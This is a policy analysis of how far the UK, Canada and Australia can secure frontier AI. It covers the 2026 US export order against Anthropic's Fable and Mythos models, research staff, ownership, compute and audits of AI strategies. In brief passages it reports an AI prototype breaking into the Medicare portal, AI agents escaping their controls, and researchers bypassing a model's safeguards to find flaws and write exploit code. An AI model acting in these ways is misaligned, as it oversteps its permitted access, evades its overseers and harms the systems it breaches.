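Britain's agreement with the US government is also a memorandum, which the two governments signed in September 2025 during Donald Trump's state visit. The White House's text of the memorandum commits both sides to promoting exports of chips, data centres and AI models, exploring secure AI infrastructure and exchanging staff between their safety institutes. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the time of the visit, but the memorandum does not oblige them to spend it.

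The memorandum was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the memorandum because it was dissatisfied with the trade talks. Neither government appears to have publicly announced that formal work has resumed. The two safety institutes can still cooperate under the agreement they signed in 2024, which the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes. But the suspension showed British ministers that Washington would hold back cooperation on AI to get concessions on other issues.

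### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected cyber security partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals using either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

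Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed the order, which cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, so outsiders could repeat the test.

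The government's reasoning is harder to check. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the order's factual and legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos took longer to reach foreign partners. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the US government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of compute. Lutnick said the two sides had worked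 to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes hospitals and financial firms losing tools they had built into their work. The order disrupted some businesses, but Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it, and they could go back to an older model. The damage would have been much worse if the order had covered every Claude model.

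Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption from the order, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Britain therefore had unusually good access to the models but still could not influence the order.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile, and events over the next few months supported that view. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quoted a US official defending the September hold on British testing: "Because they're American companies". The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had also dropped that hold by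 11 October.

### Would a model in an allied country have stayed on?

Frontier AI development in Britain would probably still have been subject to the June order if an American company controlled it. The order covered a British engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco just as much as one in London.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or "transfer (in-country)" of the models. An in-country transfer means passing the technology to someone else within a foreign country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give an Australian agency even weights already stored in Sydney.

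Hosting a model abroad may even give the US government a stronger legal case for export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never sees the weights. Sending the weights to an Australian data centre looks much more like an export. The essay also notes that the rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although the letter covered all foreigners.

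The June letter made no exception for the UK, Canada or Australia, even though all three are US allies. In 2024 the United States had dropped many export licence requirements for the UK and Australia as part of AUKUS, their three-way security pact, and Canada had long had similar treatment.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the US government could do | Would the model keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
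| American model run from the US | The developer | Order the developer to stop | No |
| American model run from an allied country | The developer | Order the developer to stop | Probably not |
| American model trained in an allied country | The developer | Order the developer to stop, though its legal claim on the weights is less clear | Probably not |
| American model with a copy in an allied government's hands | That government | Refuse the export beforehand, or stop updates | Yes, once the copy has arrived |
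| Cohere model on Canadian-owned chips | Cohere or its customer | Restrict new chips | Yes |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The user | Restrict new chips | Yes |

Training a model in Australia would change its legal position slightly, because the weights would be created there and might never be exported from the United States. But American export rules also cover some foreign products made with American technology. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have controlled the weights of advanced models directly. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, but a later administration could bring it back. In practice, the US government can order the company's managers in California to switch the model off, wherever its weights were created.

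Australia could keep using the weights if it held a copy and could run it without the developer's help. Developers will resist this because the weights are their most valuable asset, and a copy on someone else's computers is easier to steal.

### The Australian case for "access and influence"

On 18 September 2026 Australian officials told a parliamentary inquiry that the country should host frontier training "as a matter of urgency". Information Age reported that they wanted "access and influence" with the leading companies. That phrase covers several arguments, some of which do not depend on training.

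Abigail Bradshaw, who runs ASD, said her agency already had the most advanced models but relied entirely on a digital connection to the United States. Hosting the models in Australia would protect ASD against a cable failure or an outage at an American data centre, but not against another order like June's. Hosting them there requires only inference, which Anthropic already plans to do in Queensland.

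Bradshaw also suggested that Australia could force companies to let it test their newest models early and propose safety improvements. The government can demand tests from any company that sells in Australia, and its planned regulator would do so. If companies trained models in Australia, the government would also have power over those not yet on sale, like the OpenAI prototype that broke into the Medicare portal. This is the best argument for hosting training, but it applies only to models that companies choose to train in Australia, and OpenAI trained that prototype elsewhere.

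Bradshaw said ASD learns about AI agents escaping their controls "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". In November, the government proposed a legal duty to report incidents, which would fix this no matter where a company trains its models.

Cameron Gifford, of the prime minister's department, expected "much easier discussions" between the police and companies that train AI models locally. This is plausible, because the police would have people to call at a large local office. But Canada got a similar result without local training. After a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact because it had earlier banned the attacker's account without telling them.

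Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, worried about a foreign supplier that could "have a bad day and turn it off". He wants the computers, software, data and decisions to be in Australia. But an American company could still switch off a model it ran from Queensland. To prevent that, Defence needs its own copy of the weights on machines the supplier cannot reach, and staff who can maintain the model, wherever it was trained.

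Australia has already done something similar in cloud computing. In 2024 it agreed to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion over ten years to build a top secret cloud in Australia for its defence and intelligence agencies. Amazon could install a model there, but without updates it would soon fall behind the frontier. Defence could probably accept an older model for translating documents, but less easily for stopping cyber attackers with newer ones.

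### Who gains the leverage

When a country hosts a few very large investors, they also gain influence over its government. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power can shift to the government after a foreign company invests, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before building a mine, for example, the company can demand good terms because it can go elsewhere. Once it has built the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes.

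AI companies are in a better bargaining position than mining companies because their most valuable equipment wears out quickly. If a data centre needs new chips every five years, the company can threaten each time to put them in another country. A company that rents its data centre space can leave even more easily. Anthropic is leasing space in Queensland from Zerra DC, so the landlord bears most of the cost of a building that Anthropic may leave.

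The investment is also concentrated. The two Australian data centres in which frontier developers are the known or planned tenants have announced costs of about A$30 billion and A$7 billion. Anthropic's centre accounts for

30 ÷ (30 + 7) ≈ 81 per cent

of the total. A minister deciding whether to fine Anthropic would know that, even though the memorandum promises the company no favours.

In September the Australian government was considering copyright options much closer to what developers wanted than Anthony Albanese's promise in July had been. But in November it announced a safety regulator with powers to penalise those developers. The prospect of investment seems to have had more effect on copyright policy, which developers called an obstacle to training, than on safety policy, where the Medicare breach had made voters angry.

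The Australian government would be in a stronger position if it wrote the access it wants into contracts before companies build. For example, it could approve a very large data centre only if the operator reserved some capacity for a second developer, or if Defence received a copy of each model trained there. Neither condition would guarantee supply. The US government might refuse to license the copy, for instance, but Australia would find out before it had made any concessions on copyright or planning.

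### Sharing with other allies

Since June, more people have argued that middle powers, countries with less influence than the United States or China, should depend on each other instead. In Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund recommends that European countries build closer ties with Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and India. Many such ties exist, but few involve sharing a computer, budget or model.

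Canada's best-known arrangement is the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, which is meant to advance joint work on technology. White reports in *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption* that the Canadian strategy also names 12 partners, including the UK, Australia and Saudi Arabia. Hogg (2026) reported in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, was promoting the alliance at a Canadian AI conference in September. The most substantial link between the two countries is Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, a deal between private companies that both governments had reasons to want. The alliance itself does not appear to have a joint supercomputer or model.

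The UK and Canada agreed in January 2024 to look for ways to share compute. Their researchers now have more to gain from EuroHPC, which the UK joined in 2024 and Canada joined in October 2026. Unlike the bilateral agreement, the EU programme has working machines and rules for allocating time on them.

Australia and the UK signed a memorandum on safety in May 2026. Their institutes will share information about new capabilities and ways of testing models, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). This should save Australia's small institute from repeating British work. But when American developers withhold a model from the UK, Australia may also lose its second source of information about that model.

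The Five Eyes alliance, in which the three countries share intelligence with the United States and New Zealand, is much older and deeper. Its members' cyber agencies publish joint advice on AI, including a 2024 guide to running AI systems securely. Trust built through the alliance probably helped ASD get access to American models. But membership doesn't give a country the right to use those models, and in June none of the United States' four partners got an exemption.

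Other plans have so far only been announced. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for an international agreement on four safety guardrails and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, adds that the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Common standards could spare developers a different test in every country, but they would not keep a model running during a dispute.

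### Building a model together

Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords in June that the Alan Turing Institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He advises the institute and declared that interest. The estimate is reasonable for a modest model. At £2 per GPU hour, the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek reported for V3 would cost £5.6 million, excluding salaries and experiments. But the result would be a model of late-2024 quality, and free open-weight models are already much better. The minister pointed to Sovereign AI's existing support for Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, and promised to take up the proposal with the department.

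Supporters of an international project often cite Airbus, which European governments backed so that their aircraft makers could compete with Boeing. Suppose Britain, Canada and Australia pooled the main sums they have set aside for AI companies:

- the UK's £500 million fund and £180 million procurement scheme
- Canada's C$500 million growth fund and C$1.6 billion for Cohere
- Australia's A$1 billion target for critical technologies

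At the exchange rates used earlier, this comes to about US$3.1 billion. At C$4 per GPU hour, it would pay for roughly three training runs the size of Grok 4's. The three countries could therefore afford to train a model somewhat behind the frontier together if they gave up nearly everything else they plan to do with the money. They would also need about 160,000 chips like Isambard-AI's on one network to finish a run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days, and none of them has a public machine a tenth as large.

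The partners would then have to agree on where to put the chips. The host could cut off the others' access, as the United States did in June, so each government would want its own copy of the weights and enough computers in its own country to run them.

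## Measured results in the three countries

None of the three countries has secured all five things a government may want to keep. The UK has by far the most staff at frontier developers and the best access to unreleased models. Canada has the only sizeable developer of general models under domestic control, and Australia has little yet beyond plans for large data centres. The governments' role in these results is harder to determine. DeepMind, the UK's biggest asset, was founded 11 years before the country's first AI strategy.

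The results also depend on whether one counts companies by headquarters or by where the work happens. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, which runs from raw materials to finished models, but find only one of those positions located in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position by headquarters and four by location. They warn that neither kind of link gives a government control. DeepMind's London researchers work in the UK for an American-owned company, so one can cite them as evidence that the UK is doing well or that it is doing badly.

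### Researchers

Google DeepMind employed around 2,000 people in the UK in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London at the time, and about 200 staff in total by April. Anthropic had more than 200 staff, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Together, these three frontier developers employed about 2,400 people, but many of them work in sales, policy or customer support, and far fewer could lead the design of a frontier model.

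Both American newcomers plan to grow. OpenAI says London will be its largest research hub outside the United States, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* gives the new office a capacity of 544. Anthropic has taken space for 800. Together the companies will have room for 1,344 people, compared with about 400 staff now, so roughly 70 per cent of the desks are for people they have yet to hire.

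Other AI companies are also taking offices in London. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that AI firms leased 130,000 square feet there in 2024, 211,000 in 2025 and 565,000 in the first four months of 2026. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*, puts the first half of 2026 at more than 700,000 square feet, over double the total for 2025. That is more than triple Constantin's figure for 2025, so the two counts probably define AI firms or leases differently. Both show a sharp rise, but they cover AI firms in general, including those that sell products such as AI sales assistants, and not just frontier laboratories.

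The most important change of the year, which headcounts and leases don't measure, was the shift in leadership of Google's AI work from London to California. In August Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved from London to California, in charge of its AI research and operations. Demis Hassabis, who stayed in London, gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that the head of an important coding project also moved to California and that other senior people left the company. Google had merged DeepMind with its Californian laboratory in 2023, but having researchers on two continents slowed decisions and frustrated staff in both places.

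Google has opened a new London office and still calls the city an important hub. It could keep all 2,000 British jobs while the people who decide what goes into Gemini work in Mountain View. That would be a serious loss for a government that wants influence over frontier development, and it would not appear in employment figures.

Canada has no comparable total. Cohere employs researchers in Toronto and Montréal, and Google closed its Edmonton laboratory but still has offices in both cities. Cohere must create 1,000 technical jobs by 2030, about half as many as DeepMind already has in the UK. OpenAI chose Sydney for its first Australian office in 2025, but no frontier developer appears to have a large research laboratory in Australia.

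### Ownership

No British-controlled company builds frontier models. People who say otherwise are usually counting companies by location rather than ownership. *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), by the law firm CMS, includes Google DeepMind and Arm among the "domestic firms" behind £6 billion of venture capital in 2025, although Google owns DeepMind and Japan's SoftBank controls Arm.

Britain has many smaller AI companies. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group, values the leading ones at more than £45 billion in total (about US$60 billion at the exchange rate used earlier), according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’*. Google has said it may spend US$205 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than three times as much.

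American companies own 36 of the most used consumer AI tools, Chinese companies own 18 and British companies own none, according to *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026). Gemini counts as American. The ranking behind these figures combines two lists of 50, with 81 different products between them, and Illingworth could trace the headquarters of only 67. It also leaves out business software, so Cohere would not appear however well it was doing. The figures are still useful evidence of who profits when ordinary people use AI.

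### Training runs

Nobody publishes a list of where developers train their models, so researchers count models by nationality instead. They usually use Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, which its staff choose for being state of the art, historically significant or widely cited. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses it to count 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and five South Korean. The UK, Canada and France had one each. The report does not list Australia.

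The rules for assigning models to countries make a large difference to the results. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author works for an institution based there, so one model can count for several countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses the location of the authors' main organisation. The writer Dror Poleg adds up the computing used for training and divides each model's share equally among its countries.

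A laboratory in London and one in California, each counted as an institution in its own country, could design a model together and train it in Iowa.

| Method | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Any author's institution (Stanford HAI) | 1 | 1 |
| Main organisation, if that is the Californian one (Our World in Data) | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares (Poleg) | ½ | ½ |
| Where the training ran | 0 | 1 |

The UK gets very little credit for DeepMind in the Stanford figures. Google had 12 notable models in 2025, including DeepMind's, and the UK had one in total, so at most one of Google's counted as British. That is too low as a measure of where researchers work, but it may be about right as a measure of who controls the models.

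A single model a year is also too few to show a trend. One ambitious university project could double the British total without bringing any frontier training to the country, because Our World in Data includes every model that took more than 10²³ operations to train. A grant of one million GPU hours on Isambard-AI would provide 14 times that many operations, while Grok 4 took 5,000 times as many. Poleg's measure gives more weight to the largest training runs, and by that measure the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training.

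### Hardware

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. Customs records can miss chips that are smuggled or resold. For example, China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded US$0.6 billion of server exports to China.

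Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the whole of Europe, including the UK, at roughly 5 per cent of world AI compute. The Canadian share can be estimated from BCG's figure of 300 megawatts and Stanford HAI's world total of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025:

0.3 ÷ 29.6 ≈ 1 per cent

The true figure is probably a little lower, because BCG's estimate is more recent than the world total, which has grown since. Public machines hardly affect these shares. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips similar to the Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison, which is about 0.03 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents.

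Some widely quoted rankings are misleading. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United Arab Emirates with the equivalent of 23.1 million H100s, more than the whole world had installed, so it must include sites that developers have only planned. Data centre counts are no better, because a few rooms of office servers and a campus with 100,000 AI chips each count as one data centre. Sources also disagree on the counts. Illingworth ranks the UK second in the world, with 602 data centres, while Stanford HAI ranks China second.

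Hardware can also be located in one country and owned by a company from another. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If Microsoft installs chips near Sydney, Australia's share of compute by location rises, and so does the share that American companies own.

### Access and the combined figures

Access has no standard measure. The closest is the number of models an institute has tested, but that is a poor guide to how long the testers had or whether the developer changed anything. The clearest distinction is between governments that see models before release and those that have to wait. Britain usually sees them before release, though the 17-day gap in September showed that Washington can interrupt this access. The model credits for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory are a different kind of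 access. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (Koopman, 2026) describes them as a way for researchers to use the companies' technology, which does not give officials a say over its release.

| What is measured | UK | Canada | Australia | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: all staff at leading developers, early 2026 | About 2,000 at Google DeepMind, 200 at OpenAI, over 200 at Anthropic | No comparable total; Cohere and Google are the main employers | No large research laboratory known | Main laboratories of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | No comparable total; Mistral and Meta have laboratories in Paris |
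| Ownership: developers of general models based and controlled there, late 2026 | None near the frontier | Cohere, behind the frontier | None of any size | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Mistral, behind the frontier |
| Training: notable models in 2025, by authors' institutions | 1 | 1 | Not listed | 50 | 1 |
| Hardware: share of world AI compute by location, 2025–26 | Part of Europe's roughly 5% | About 1% | Part of the 18% outside the US and China | 72% | Part of Europe's roughly 5% |
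| Access: government testing of unreleased models, late 2026 | Regular but voluntary; interrupted in September | Depends on agreements | Depends on agreements; new law planned | Regular; can also delay other countries' access | No regular national access known; EU law lets the European Commission evaluate models on sale |

The training row counts models by nationality, so even the UK's figure of one does not mean that anyone trained a notable model in the country.

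### What policy can claim in London

DeepMind was founded before any British AI strategy existed, and it helped build the pool of researchers that drew OpenAI to London in 2023. The recent expansion is a better test of these strategies because it followed several years of active policy.

OpenAI announced its research hub in February 2026, citing the UK's "unique concentration of world-class talent" and a culture of collaboration between disciplines. Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) adds universities and scientific institutions to these reasons. Mike Wiseman of the property developer British Land told CNBC, "It's all about talent." Neither OpenAI nor Wiseman seems to have mentioned public supercomputers, Growth Zones or the Sovereign AI fund, which mostly help smaller companies.

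Companies have reasons to flatter a city where they are recruiting, so these statements are only moderately good evidence. But a company trying to flatter would normally praise the government's programmes too, especially when the technology secretary was welcoming the announcement. Decades of public spending on universities did much to produce the talent. That supports the case for research funding and visas, but not for crediting a plan published in 2025.

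OpenAI's decisions in April provide stronger evidence. It paused Stargate UK, blaming regulation and energy costs, and about a week later announced the permanent office for 544 people. Expensive electricity apparently deterred it from installing chips in Britain but not from hiring researchers there. The company made opposite decisions about two of the five things, so a government should not expect cheaper power to attract researchers, or a good supply of researchers to attract training runs.

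OpenAI and Anthropic expanded in London even though the UK had not carried out its planned copyright reform for text and data mining. According to CMS, the government's dashboard showed in early 2026 that work on this part of the action plan had not begun, and ministers dropped their preferred exception in March. A copyright exception was therefore not needed to keep research staff, although its absence may still have kept commercial training runs out.

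OpenAI is also expanding in Ireland, where its planned hiring reached 450 in October (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). By comparison, its London office has room for about 344 more people than the company employed there in April. Ireland has nothing on the scale of Isambard-AI, the AI Security Institute or the Sovereign AI fund. The Dublin jobs probably involve less research, and Ireland offers access to the EU market and a long record of hosting American technology firms. Even so, the comparison should make British ministers cautious about crediting their policy for every new OpenAI job in London.

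Of the recent policy instruments, the AI Security Institute has the best claim to have attracted frontier AI development. About 60 of Anthropic's London staff are safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). That is up to 30 per cent of the office, and the institute has trained and recruited people with the same skills in the city. But DeepMind had a safety team in London long before the institute existed, and Anthropic takes safety research more seriously than most companies do. Judging the institute's effect would require knowing where those 60 people worked before and whether Anthropic considered hiring them elsewhere.

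### Moving researchers between companies

New jobs in London may go to researchers who already work there. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, acknowledged that the company had hired from DeepMind before and said its pay would be "very competitive" with DeepMind's. City AM reports that senior AI engineers at Google in the UK can earn well over £1 million in total. Constantin describes British start-ups struggling to compete with these companies for staff.

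If OpenAI fills its 344 empty desks and half the recruits already work for other London AI companies, the city gains only 172 AI workers, an effect economists call displacement. Britain may even lose something if the other half of the recruits would otherwise have founded companies. But a researcher unhappy at DeepMind can now change employer without leaving London, so the new offices may keep some people who would otherwise have gone to San Francisco.

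A rising headcount can also hide departures. The simplest measure of retention is

retention rate = people still in the country after five years ÷ people there at the start

None of the three governments appears to publish a retention rate for frontier researchers. A city that starts with 100 of these researchers, loses 30 and gains 50 has 20 per cent more than before, but has kept only 70 per cent of the original group. If the 30 who left were the most experienced, the city may be worse off.

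American policy also makes these results harder to interpret. Stanford HAI estimates that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. If fewer people move there from all countries, the UK, Canada and Australia will keep more of their researchers even if their own policies achieve nothing. Evaluators would have to compare the three countries with similar ones that had no such programmes.

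### France as a comparison

France resembles Canada on ownership and the UK on research. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, three years before France's first AI strategy. DeepMind announced a Paris laboratory in March 2018, when Emmanuel Macron launched that strategy. It is unclear whether the strategy attracted DeepMind or only affected the timing of its announcement. In 2023, Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and two researchers from Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris.

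Mistral is the best evidence that foreign laboratories can train the founders of a domestic company. American companies owned both the laboratories its founders left, which makes American ownership of DeepMind a less convincing explanation for Britain's lack of a national developer. London had many more researchers trained in such laboratories. Some of them, including David Silver, started companies there, but none of those companies has yet become an established developer of general models.

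State support may have helped Mistral. The French public investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in its first funding round, though an American venture capital firm led it. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, invested €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of Mistral. Mistral grew without a government stake on the scale of Canada's in Cohere, and investors outside France supplied much of the money. It gives France a domestic alternative to American developers, but it is not at the frontier because its models are behind the best American ones.

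Total public spending does not explain the difference. Between 2013 and 2024, the UK awarded US$1.6 billion in public AI contracts and France US$320 million, according to Stanford HAI. These contracts mostly bought AI for public services, so they are a poor measure of how much each government helped developers. They still show that a government can be a large customer for AI without its country producing a national model company.

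France has a clearer advantage in electricity, about two-thirds of which comes from nuclear plants. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031, with 37 per cent of it in France. France's share would be nearly 7.8 gigawatts, about nine times Canada's federal target for 2030. The forecast generously assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. If they do, France will have gained the hardware mainly because of nuclear power decisions it made in the 1970s.

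### Audits of whole strategies

No national auditor in the three countries appears to have examined whether an AI strategy kept frontier developers. The closest British audit, a 2024 National Audit Office report, covered AI use inside government. It found that a draft strategy did not settle who was responsible overall, how to fund the work or how to measure performance. The next government's action plan had 50 numbered actions and a public dashboard, which at least made progress easier to follow.

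In February 2025, a House of Lords committee warned that the UK risked becoming an "incubator economy", whose start-ups grow under foreign owners. The government has since launched the Sovereign AI fund, which is based on the same diagnosis but usually invests too little to change who owns a large company. The Commons business committee's report of November 2026 was about safety powers, and Jonathan Reynolds rejected its main request, a frontier AI law. Neither the committee nor the government tested whether earlier policy had brought developers to Britain.

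Canada's two official evaluations are the most thorough, but they covered research and training in more depth than company ownership. The government in effect responded by keeping the institutes and adding more chairs in 2026, along with new money for companies. Australia's plan is only a year old and its planned laws are not yet in force, so there is little to audit yet.

Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents from most of 47 countries, the EU and the OECD with the industries those countries have. They find that governments tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and overlook the materials, chip design, packaging and networking equipment that these products depend on. Britain's hardware plan is a partial exception. The finding also suggests that a country may have something frontier developers need but not mention it in its strategy, in which case its government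 is unlikely to use it in bargaining.

### Thirty-eight actions out of 50

techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) points out that much of the progress behind the British government's count of 38 completed actions was in planning compute, designating zones and setting up institutions, while many of the actions closest to practical results were still under way. techUK represents technology companies and took part in the government's announcements that week, so it had little reason to be harsh.

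Every action also counts equally. Launching a scholarship adds one to the total, and so does reforming copyright, which might decide whether a company can train a commercial model in the country. The total doesn't fall when a project goes wrong. After OpenAI paused Stargate UK, the action of creating the Growth Zones still counted as complete because the zones existed.

A retention measure would list researchers, companies or training projects and later record where each one was. It would count departures, which a list of completed actions cannot do. For example, Britain could complete all 50 actions in the same year that DeepMind's remaining leaders moved to California.

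### Working down £68 billion

DSIT reported in January 2026, citing its own analysis, that companies had pledged £68 billion for AI since January 2025. That is far more than the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, but companies can delay or drop what they have pledged.

DSIT links £28.2 billion of investment to the five Growth Zones. This is presumably part of the £68 billion, which would leave almost £40 billion not linked to them. If the £28.2 billion includes Blackstone's £10 billion campus at Blyth, which predates the zones, at most £18.2 billion of it is new.

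| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged for AI since January 2025 | £68 billion |
| Linked to a Growth Zone | £28.2 billion |
| Left after removing Blackstone's earlier plan, if DSIT included it | £18.2 billion |
| Confirmed as spent | No published total |
| Shown to have depended on the policy | None |

Companies have probably spent some money in the zones on land, design and early building work. But there is no total for that spending, and no comparison with similar sites outside the zones, so no one can show that the zones caused any of it. They probably did lead to some extra spending, which could be billions of pounds.

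An example shows how quickly the figure might shrink. Suppose companies eventually spend the whole £18.2 billion, and 30 per cent of it would not have come to Britain without the zones. The policy would then have added

£18.2 billion × 0.30 ≈ £5.5 billion

of data centres. If 60 per cent of that paid for imported chips and other equipment, about £2.2 billion would go to suppliers and workers in Britain, or roughly 3 per cent of the original £68 billion. The percentages are guesses. A minister who mainly wants hardware could fairly claim the £5.5 billion, since the imported chips would still be in the country, but not the £68 billion.

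The public supercomputers are much smaller, but their effect is easier to assess. Isambard-AI is running, and no company would have bought its chips to give British academics and start-ups free use of them, so almost none of that hardware would be there without public funding.
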